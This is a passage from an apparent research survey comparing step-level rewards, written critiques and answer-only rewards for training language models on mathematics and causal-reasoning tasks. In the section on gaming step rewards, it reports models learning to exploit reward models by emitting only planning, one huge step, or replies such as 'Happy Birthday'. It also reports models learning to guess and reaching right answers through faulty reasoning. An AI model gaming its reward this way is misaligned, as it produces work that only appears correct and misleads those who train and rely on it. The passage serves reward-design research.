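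Models resisted feedback most when it conflicted with a deeply learned habit. Jiang and colleagues asked models to multiply five-digit numbers as though the digits belonged to base 16. The Claude models were nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication after a few rounds of feedback, but no model got above 20% on the base-16 version after ten rounds. The critiques were also less reliable on the base-16 version, which explains part of the failure. Models may similarly resist a critique that tells them to disregard a familiar correlation, though nobody has tested this on causal questions with comparable care. The study also can't show how such critiques would affect answers that were right from the start, because the feedback stopped as soon as a model answered correctly.

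## Training experiments in mathematics: step labels and critiques against answer rewards

The experiments in conversation did not change the models' weights. The most direct comparisons of the two signals in training come from mathematics. A program can easily check a mathematical answer against a key, and someone who knows the subject can usually tell whether a step is right by reading it, so researchers can train on either signal using the same problems.

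### Similar answers, different reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind ran an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They counted wrong final answers and had human raters look for mistakes in the reasoning behind right ones. Their *trace error*, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step, is the closest measure in mathematics to a rate of spurious success.

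One model learned only from final answers. It saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and then learned to imitate those that had reached the right answer. The process was repeated for several rounds. Another model learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. (This is process-level feedback in a generous sense, since the model receives a demonstration and no judgement of its own reasoning.)

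At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one selected by a second model. The second model was an *outcome reward model*, trained to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, or a *process reward model*, trained on human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

| What the model learned from | What chose its final solution | Wrong answers | Trace error |
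|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In the first two rows, the models got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning errors almost twice as often. When Uesato and colleagues took the model trained on human solutions and trained it further on final answers, its share of wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to be meaningful.

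The trace error rates are noisy. Raters checked 200 right answers per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, the rate if both raters had to see an error, and 31.7%, the rate if one was enough. Some of the errors are also fairly harmless. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to say how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplies 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". The rater was right to mark this as wrong, though it looks more like garbled English than a false belief about masks.

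Better reasoning also didn't carry over to unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from another data set, every model got 60–70% of the answers wrong, and the error rates showed no clear pattern by training signal.

### A reward model that disagreed with its own labels

Although the outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, its predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%).

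If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, a human labels the first three steps correct and the last two incorrect. The outcome labels are "incorrect" for all five, because the final answer is wrong. After step two, a reward model trained on outcome labels has only the first two steps as input, and both are correct. Most solutions that start this way reach the right answer, so the model predicts success, which matches the human label for step two but contradicts the outcome label. Outcome labels are, in effect, very noisy step labels, and training on many solutions averages out much of the noise.

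This can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at final steps alone. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer independently, so a model trained to predict right answers ends up checking the reasoning. That would also explain the last row of the table, where training on the outcome reward model's scores gave a trace error of 5.5%, against 12.4% for training on the answers directly, even though all the labels came from final answers.

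The effect depends on wrong steps leading to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that it may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom produces the right number. If a false causal step regularly led to the correct answer "no", an outcome reward model would presumably learn to score that step highly.

In this experiment, choosing solutions with step labels was barely better than choosing them with outcome labels (3.5% trace error against 4.4%). But the process reward model was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions and started from the outcome reward model's weights, so the two models were unlikely to differ much.

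### Eight hundred thousand step labels

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model built from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered cases such as valid but subtly misleading steps. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They knew the right final answer but had no reference solution.

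The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the reward model missed, so labelling it is especially informative. A later simulation suggested that this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. The finished set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

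A process reward model is a language model trained on such labels to predict, after each step of a solution, whether that step's label is positive. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the predicted probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution whose three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.34, while one with three steps at 0.9 scores 0.73 and ranks higher.

In an experiment by Lightman and colleagues, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one. They report that the process reward model's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model's on 72.4%, and the majority answer on 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the corresponding figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

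The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, and the outcome reward model had more than ten times as many, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which three small reward models were trained on the same solutions. The large process reward model supplied labels in place of humans. One small model received its label for each step, and another received its single label for the whole solution, which was positive only if every step passed. The third received the usual check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every data size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and the large model's whole-solution labels came second.

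This separates two advantages of step labels. The single label rejects a right answer reached through a wrong step, which is why it beat the answer check. Step labels also locate the error. Lightman and colleagues consider the single label the fairer baseline because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of lucky right answers. Lucky right answers are the problem in correcting causal beliefs, so the answer check seems the more relevant comparison, and step labels beat it by more than they beat the single label.

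Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. They found that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging solutions. Using this reward model to pick the best of 1,860 attempts doesn't change how the generating model writes solutions. To change that, one has to use the reward model in training.

### Step labels without human labellers

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated them by having a model finish each partial solution several times, a sampling method that Jia and colleagues later analysed. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard* label is 1 if any continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise.

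*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the method to a small sum. Given x = 51,290 and y = 90,718, a model has to find 3x, then 2y, then their total. It writes 3x = 153,770, which should be 153,870. It gets 2y = 181,436 right, and its total of 335,206 is therefore 100 too low. Suppose that we sample ten continuations after each of the first two steps, with these invented counts:

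| Cut after | Is the step true? | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 153,770 | No | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2y = 181,436 | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total = 335,206 | No | None (the answer is fixed) | 0 | 0 |

One continuation happened to recalculate 3x, so the false first step has a good hard label. The true second step has a bad label because no continuation from there repaired the earlier error. The labels measure how promising the solution is at each point, which is related to, but different from, whether the latest step is true. Wang and colleagues used hard labels with eight continuations. If a model recovers from a false step one time in ten, at least one of eight continuations will recover with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, so the false step gets a good label 57% of the time.

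*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives a formal definition of step correctness under which a solution with any incorrect step must have a wrong final answer, which rules out spurious success.

Wang and colleagues also used the labels for training, to compare the two signals. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An outcome reward model scored the finished solution in one condition, and a process reward model scored every step in the other.

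| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards improved results by 0.8 to 2.4 points over outcome rewards. Both reward models learned from the same answer keys, so the gain must come from spreading that information more usefully over the steps. The step labels took a lot of extra computation because they required eight continuations for each step of roughly 440,000 solutions.

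*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. The labels don't depend on human annotators or on whether a continuation happens to reach the right answer. The warehouse example has no equivalent, because a proof checker could confirm that a prediction about repainting follows from a causal graph, but not that the graph is right.

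### How models game step rewards

A process reward model that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor target for training. In training, a model tries thousands of ways of writing and repeats whatever scores highly, including things that no labeller saw. If the reward model gives high scores to steps that merely look plausible, the trained model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable", according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps brings back the weakness that RLVR removed by checking answers with a program.

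Even the arithmetic can create a loophole. The textbook gives a common form of step reward:

r_t = log q(step t is correct)

where q is the reward model's probability. Adding these rewards up gives the logarithm of Lightman and colleagues' product. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each extra step costs something. Four steps at 0.95 total −0.21, while two steps at 0.95 total −0.10, and a model can improve its score by simply writing less.

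Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the OpenAI labels and found that models trained against it gamed the reward in three ways. Some wrote preliminary thinking but never solved the problem, some put everything into a single very long step, and others replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This last group received high rewards because their replies contained no mathematical errors and the reward model scored each step without information about whether another would follow.

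Cheng and colleagues blame the first kind on the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of all rewards from that step on. Suppose a solution has two planning steps with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, then a faulty calculation with a reward of −0.5. The credits are

Step 1: 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.2

Step 2: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

Step 3: −0.5

Training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, until the model only plans. This explanation leaves out the average reward that training algorithms subtract. Their fix is to credit each step with the *lowest* reward from that point on. All three steps then get −0.5, much as they would if the final answer were marked wrong.

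With sums, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics tests was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With minimums, training stayed stable for over 200 updates, but the model began gaming the reward at update 270. Gaming appeared in every run that relied only on the process reward model. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the training problems held it off.

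That mixture can fail too. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards, one model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers, and the run collapsed within five updates. The answer check accepted these solutions, and the process reward model's training data had contained no such repetition.

Other repairs link the step reward to the outcome. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) makes each step's reward depend on the earlier steps and the eventual answer, and reports more resistance to gaming. For code, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code. These two designs could affect spurious success differently. A step reward that estimates the chance of a right answer will favour any shortcut that works. Gating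 the reasoning reward on success leaves room to judge the reasoning of successful solutions separately, including those that succeeded spuriously.

### What step rewards add to answer checks

By 2025, leading developers had trained strong reasoning models with answer checks alone. Cheng and colleagues note that the team behind DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known of these models, listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The practical question then became whether step rewards add anything to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

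Cheng and colleagues' own results suggest that they can. The figures are average scores on the five tests:

| Model | Untrained | Answer checks only | Step rewards only | Step rewards, answer checks on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step rewards alone roughly matched answer checks, and the mixture beat both. Its average gain of 5 points over answer checks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one test, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and answer checks scored 60.0%. Scores on AMC23 move in steps of 2.5%, which implies about 40 questions, so the difference is nine questions. For the other two models, the gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points are spread more evenly over the tests and so are more convincing.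 All the scores come from the best version of each model saved during training, which favors methods whose results fluctuate more.

Training with step rewards also took only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test. That count excludes the work of making the process reward model, which in this case includes collecting several hundred thousand human labels.

Some evidence counts against step rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes an extensive search for useful step rewards on deductive problems. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps in several ways, rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and scored the steps using a language model judge, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of this helped, for three model sizes and two data sets. A plausible reward for linear algebra was also very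 different from one for logic. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites similar findings for existing process reward models, which typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

Step rewards probably help in mathematics when there is already a good process reward model for that kind of problem and answer checks are used to limit its errors. The gain is probably a few points. But Cheng and colleagues measured right answers, and in Uesato and colleagues' experiment that measure didn't show the difference between training on steps and training on answers. A step reward might halve the number of right answers with bad reasoning without changing accuracy, and we would only find out by having someone read the solutions.

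### Training on written critiques

It is hard to get the effect of a written critique into a model's weights. A model that only practises answering, receiving a critique and trying again may learn to use critiques well without improving its first attempts.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested two ways around this. In *self-distillation*, a model attempts a problem, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes good revised answers more likely as first attempts, when the model sees only the original problem. In *feedback modelling*, the model also learns to predict the critique, word by word.

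Self-distillation needs a careful choice of baseline. GRPO, the usual algorithm for RLVR, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem, so its update is zero when all the rewards are equal. If 95% of revised answers are right, all the answers in a group of eight will be right 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the update will then be zero even if the model's first attempts are mostly wrong. Song and colleagues instead use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline. If only 10% of those are right, every correct revision scores 0.9 above the baseline.

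The case for feedback modelling is strongest when success is rare. The untrained model solved a puzzle called Binary Matrix 0.1% of the time, so an answer reward would have a success to reinforce in only about one of every thousand attempts, while the other 999 could still each receive a critique.

The learner was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 235 billion wrote the critiques. At test time, the learner had one attempt and no critique. MATH500 is a subset of MATH. The names in brackets refer to two sets of training problems.

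| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, critique and second attempt | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

The gains are very large on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, and on Shortest Path, but on MATH500 they are 2 to 6 points over the better GRPO result. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles were very similar, whereas the mathematics problems differed more. In their examples, critiques helped a model abandon unproductive behavior such as declaring every problem impossible, which it had continued to do when trained with an answer reward.

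They also ran the control that Chang and Geng's main experiment lacked. They replaced the critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct") and trained with self-distillation as before. The models did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques helped beyond indicating whether the answer was right. The models received no critiques during testing, so the improvement persisted without the feedback.

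One concern is that the new methods can use two attempts and a critique from a much larger model for each problem, so they need more compute than ordinary GRPO. The runs in the second GRPO column had the same kind of help and mostly gained little from it, which suggests that the extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. The size of the critic is a bigger concern. A model with 235 billion parameters can often solve problems that one with 8 billion can't, and its critiques may pass on the solutions. The learner would then be picking up a stronger model's knowledge, and it's unclear what would happen with a critic no better than the learner.

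Related methods use critiques differently. Critique Fine-Tuning (2025) trains a model to write critiques of flawed solutions, rather than to copy good ones as in ordinary fine-tuning. Critique-GRPO combines written critiques with numerical rewards. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), the feedback itself is learned.

### From mathematical steps to causal ones

A person can usually check a line of algebra from what is on the page, but if a trace in the warehouse example never mentions the dock, a checker has nothing to compare "red shelves make packages fall" with. A labeller who knows about confounding could still mark the inference as unsupported, but a process reward model trained on such marks might learn to reject every causal claim presented without an experiment.

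Chang and Geng claim that process reward models cannot detect rung collapse, which is partly a claim that these models miss what reasoning leaves out. They didn't compare their causal critique with a process reward model, but the mathematical work gives the claim a little support. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up as they started. The model solving it counted five ways out of 30 and answered 1/6. It had overlooked that Bob now has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so the answer is 1/3. The process reward model accepted the step. "Happy Birthday" was rewarded for a similar reason, because it contained nothing to object to. However, OpenAI's process reward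 model also missed a simple algebra mistake, so omissions weren't its only weakness, and nobody had trained it to look for common causes.

In mathematics, a wrong step usually produces a wrong number, so an answer reward already penalises most bad reasoning, and an outcome reward model can learn to recognise bad steps without step labels. On a yes-or-no causal question, bad reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer. Step labels from people who know the real causes could therefore help more on causal questions than in mathematics, while labels estimated from sampled answers would be less useful.

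## Training experiments on causal questions

The studies that train models on causal questions don't directly test whether step labels help more there than in mathematics. In most of them, the question includes the causal graph, so the model has to calculate from the right causes but doesn't have to identify them. A model could become very good at this and still be wrong about what causes what when it isn't given the graph.

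### Rewarding the right probability

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions about randomly generated graphs. Each graph has ten variables that are either 0 or 1. The question lists every arrow and every probability, then asks for the distribution of one variable. An association question might ask about variable v6 given an observation that v8 is 1. An intervention question might ask about v6 after someone sets v8 to 1. A counterfactual question combines an observation with a hypothetical intervention.

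In this format, the warehouse question would state that the dock affects both shelf colour and falls, give the probabilities, and ask how often packages would fall if somebody painted every shelf red. The right answer is 0.4, but a model that confuses painting the shelves red with observing that they are red will answer 0.64. The list of arrows has none from colour to falls, so the model never has to work out for itself whether red paint causes falls.

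In the RLVR condition, the model wrote out its reasoning, and a program gave it a reward of 0.8 for an answer correct to two decimal places and 0.2 for a readable format. The comparison was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce text it is given, in this case the correct answer with no reasoning. Each level had 8,000 training questions. The test questions used different graphs, and the main results leave out questions where the observation or intervention didn't measurably change the answer.

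| Trained and tested on | Model size | Before training, with reasoning | After RLVR | After supervised training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| Association | 3B | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Association | 7B | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| Association | 32B | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |

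RLVR did much better than training to answer immediately for the two larger models, but the comparison was uneven because RLVR lets the model write out its reasoning. For the same reason, the 32B model with no further training beat the version trained to answer immediately. Lu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with the 7B model. They had it write 32 solutions to each training question, kept the ones with correct answers, and trained it to reproduce them. This version scored 75.8% on intervention questions and 40.4% on association questions. Written reasoning therefore accounts for about half of RLVR's lead on interventions and none of it on associations.

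The fairer comparison also selects reasoning by its final answer. In every condition of the study, the model learns from answers, so the study can't show how well step labels or critiques would have worked.

Association questions were harder than intervention questions here, although Pearl ranks association below intervention. His ranking is based on the information a question requires, and these questions provide all of it. To work out the effect of an intervention, the model fixes one variable and calculates forwards. With an observation, the model also has to reason backwards, because the observation carries information about the variable's causes.

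The same fact explains why training on one level sometimes transferred well to another. The 32B model trained only on association questions got 97.5% on intervention questions, as good as the one trained on intervention questions. The 7B model got 87.5% after training on association questions and 90.4% after training on intervention questions. Transfer from intervention to association was weaker, especially for the 7B model, which got 39.7% on association questions, compared with 57.4% when trained on them. These results are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the models read the graph in the question and didn't have to infer it from associations. They also show that rewarding answers about associations doesn't necessarily teach a model to treat interventions as observations.

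### What the reward changed in the reasoning

Lu and colleagues had another language model, o4-mini, look for errors of derivation in 80 reasoning traces per level. These errors include misusing a rule of probability, ignoring a dependence between variables, and treating an intervention as an observation. After RLVR, the share of the 7B model's traces with such an error fell from 40% to 16% on intervention questions and from 68% to 50% on association questions. Nobody had marked a single step, so an answer reward can reduce conceptual errors as well as wrong answers. (The first author agreed with o4-mini on 25 of 30 traces, and the counts don't separate rung collapse from the other errors.)

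The 32B model improved for a different reason. Its accuracy on associations rose by 19 points, but its error rate hardly changed, staying at 5% for interventions and falling from 29% to 28% for associations. It may have improved partly because it organised its calculations better. A model can add up the probabilities of every combination of the relevant variables at once, which takes 256 products with eight variables, or it can eliminate one or two variables at a time. On association questions, RLVR cut the 32B model's use of the first method from 17.5% of traces to 3.8% and doubled its use of the second. This is an improvement in reasoning, but it has little to do with identifying causes and effects.

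Before training, the 3B model attempted a step-by-step calculation on most intervention questions and usually got it wrong. After training, 80% of its traces contained no such calculation and just stated an answer. This raised its accuracy from 24% to 90% on the easiest questions, where at most two variables matter and the model can almost read the answer from the tables. On questions of medium difficulty, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 8.6%. Four times as much training made little difference. Training reinforced guessing because the model's guesses on easy questions often earned a reward, while its attempts at sound reasoning seldom did.

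### Why counterfactual questions resisted training

No method worked on counterfactual questions. After training on them, the 32B model scored 16.4% with RLVR and 18.1% with supervised answers. The standard solution uses a *twin network*, which has one copy of the graph for what happened and another for the hypothetical case, with the same chance factors feeding both. None of the traces that Lu and colleagues reviewed, from before or after training, contained an attempt at this method. Describing it in the prompt didn't help much.

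The training questions may be partly to blame. Lu and colleagues removed the counterfactual test questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference, which left 712 of the 8,000. RLVR raised the 7B model's accuracy from 38% to 66% on the full set and from 7% to 14% on the 712. About 98% of the trained model's correct answers were therefore to questions where it could ignore the observation, the intervention or both. If the training set had a similar mix, as seems likely, nearly all the rewards went to answers that didn't require counterfactual reasoning.

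Rewarding correct answers can favour a sound method in the long run only if the model sometimes uses that method, and here the model never did. A demonstration or a critique could in principle teach the method, but the prompt's failure suggests that a description alone isn't enough.

The models could handle simpler counterfactuals. On 790 CLadder questions with three or four variables and no chance involved in how causes produce effects, the 7B model improved from 67% to 85% with RLVR, and the 32B model scored 99% before training. The larger test seems to be difficult because the models must work out what an observation implies about hidden chance factors and then apply that to the hypothetical case.

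### Harder answers to guess

A model that guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question is rewarded half the time. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) reduces this problem by making the model predict every variable that the causal system determines, not only the one the question is about. If ten variables have two equally likely values each, a guess at all ten is completely right once in 1,024 attempts. A false belief about one causal link is also more likely to show, because it can make the model mispredict another variable even when it answers the question correctly.

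Astorga and colleagues take their questions from simulators, which are small programs that language models write one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. Most variables in training have meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about the world. The reward depends only on the answer. The team reports that training on these simulators improved causal reasoning about unfamiliar medical content and on other researchers' tests, and that moving gradually from small systems to large ones helped.

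This makes correct answers easy to produce, but the model again receives the causal system as part of the question, as code or as a description. Applying the method to real knowledge requires turning a text into a simulator, which can introduce errors. When a 7-billion-parameter model converted a scoring system for strokes into code one variable at a time, 52 of 100 attempts passed the checks and matched a reference version researchers had verified. When it wrote the whole program at once, only 20 did. If a mistake gets past the checks, training will reward the model for answers that match the simulator but are wrong about strokes.

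### Rewarding two answers together

Hüyük and colleagues also trained models on their inconsistency rate, which scores a factual and a counterfactual answer together. They had the model answer both questions several times, with enough randomness that the replies varied. A program then ranked the pairs of answers, and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trained the model to make higher-ranked replies more likely relative to lower-ranked ones.

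At the party where Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 2, the correct answers are that Dave is happy and that he wouldn't be if Anna weren't happy. For each of four relationships (necessity, sufficiency, and their two "absent" versions), the program gives a point if the two answers put this case in the right category.

| Is Dave happy? | Would he be if Anna weren't? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 |
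| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 |

The program therefore ranks "yes, no" above "yes, yes", and both above the other two pairs. In the third row, the counterfactual answer is correct but gets no credit, because saying that Dave is unhappy whether or not Anna is happy implies that her mood makes no difference. If the program judged each answer separately, it would rank that "no" above a "yes" on the counterfactual question, whatever the model had said about the actual party.

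This is an outcome signal, because the program scores only the yes or no in each answer, not the reasoning, but it still constrains the causal belief. A model that treats Anna's mood as irrelevant to Dave's has to give the same answer to both questions, so it can't score 4 at this party. A model that assumes Dave's mood always follows Anna's will answer "yes, no" and score 4. But at a party where Dave gets 11 candies, he is happy regardless, so the right answers are "yes, yes" and the same model scores 3. With candy counts drawn evenly from 1 to 12, Anna's mood makes a difference when Bill gets at least 6 and Dave fewer than 10, which happens at 7/12 × 9/12 = 44% of parties, so a model with either false belief often loses points.

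Hüyük and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the candy puzzle. Training on factual questions alone reduced factual errors, and training on counterfactual questions alone reduced counterfactual errors, but neither improved the model's judgement of whether Anna's happiness was *sufficient* for Dave's. These two conditions used twice as many parties, so that every method had the same number of examples. Ranking the pairs jointly reduced all three kinds of error. This is good evidence that a model can learn correct answers without learning the causal relationship behind them, and that better-chosen questions can fix this without feedback on the reasoning.

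The advantage of ranking pairs was less clear on the three realistic problems, which were about cancer treatment, power lines and school mathematics. The figures below are average inconsistency rates relative to the untrained model, so 0.5 means training halved inconsistency and anything above 1 means training increased it. The "demonstrations" are correct answers that a language model wrote after being told whether the answer was yes or no.

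| Tested on | Demonstrations | DPO, answers ranked separately | DPO, pairs ranked jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practised relationship | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Other effects of the same cause | 1.14 | 1.42 | 1.80 |
| Other causes of the same effect | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| The overall effect, after practising both links | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The second link, after practising the first and the overall effect | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
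| The first link, after practising the second and the overall effect | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Ranking pairs jointly beat ranking answers separately in four of the six rows, mostly by small amounts, and was the best of the three methods in two rows. It also did the most damage to the model's answers about other effects of the same cause. Perhaps the joint reward strengthened the model's belief that removing this cause changes outcomes, and the model then applied that belief to outcomes that would stay the same. Including some unaffected outcomes in training would test this explanation.

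### Teaching a causal rule

*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), by Vashishtha and colleagues, describes teaching a model a general rule, or *axiom*, through many examples. One such axiom is transitivity: if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. Vashishtha and colleagues trained a 67-million-parameter model from scratch on short causal chains, each paired with a question about two of the variables and the correct yes-or-no answer. The model then answered questions about longer chains, chains stated in reverse order, and branching graphs about as well as far larger general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

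The labels in this method are answers, but the researchers choose the questions so that applying the rule is the simplest way to answer them all correctly. The method suits correcting beliefs about how causes combine. It would not help much with the red shelves, because it requires the model to accept "X causes Y" as a premise, and in the warehouse that premise is the belief that needs correcting.

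### Supervised causal graphs

Training can also require a causal graph as part of the response. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a graph, reason from it and then answer. They built the training data from CLadder. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, each question with its correct graph in formal notation, and it wrote out a description of the variables and arrows, a series of reasoning steps and an answer. They kept the 6,357 examples whose answers matched CLadder's, then increased the number to 25,368 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows.

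Training uses ordinary next-word prediction on the whole response, so a reversed or missing arrow counts as an error even when the final answer is correct.

The reasoning steps are less reliable than the graphs, because the automatic check looked only at the final answer. A CLadder example that Li and colleagues reproduce shows what this can miss. A husband and wife may each set an alarm, and the husband's behaviour affects the wife's. The question is whether the husband's setting the alarm makes it more likely to ring, apart from any influence through the wife. The correct calculation holds her behaviour as it would be if he didn't set it:

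0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) + 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) ≈ 0.32

The worked solution in CLadder gives this formula in symbols but then substitutes the wrong numbers:

0.74 × (0.86 − 0.41) + 0.24 × (0.54 − 0.08) = 0.32

The left side is actually 0.44. Both numbers are positive, so the answer is "yes" either way, and a program that checks only the answer would accept the faulty line. Filtering training data for process-level feedback by answer can therefore leave in examples that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

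Li and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,906 held-out CLadder questions. They also trained versions of these models on the same training questions with only the answers. The prompting column shows each original model's best result from five ways of asking it to reason.

| Model | Best prompting, no training | Trained on answers only | Trained on graph, reasoning and answer |
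|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 74.3% | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.3% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 67.6% | 92.8% |

The full training beat training on answers alone by 3 to 25 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to structured causal reasoning, but the answer-only version lacked both the graph and the reasoning steps, so we can't tell which one helped. Writing out any reasoning could account for much of the gain. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a 7B model trained on its own correct reasoning, with no instruction to draw a graph, did 18 points better on interventions than one trained on answers alone. Li and colleagues' full training also gave the models thousands of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Separating these effects would require training one version on the same solutions without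 the graph, and another on the graph and the answer without the steps.

Constructing the graph is also easier than it sounds, because CLadder questions state the direct effects in words, such as that the wife "has a direct effect on alarm clock". The model mostly has to copy them into another format. The models were already fairly good at this before training. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated Llama's graphs 8.49 on average before training and 9.56 afterwards, apparently out of 10.

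WIQA is a better test of transfer because its questions differ in form from CLadder's. They ask how a change would affect a process described in a short text. All four models scored 4 to 7 points higher on WIQA after the full training than after training on answers alone. Each comparison uses only 212 questions, for which Li and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 points, so no single gain is convincing, but the consistent direction suggests a small real benefit. Three of the four models scored slightly lower on WIQA after training on answers alone than with prompting, even though that training had improved their CLadder scores.

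### Rewards for the graph itself

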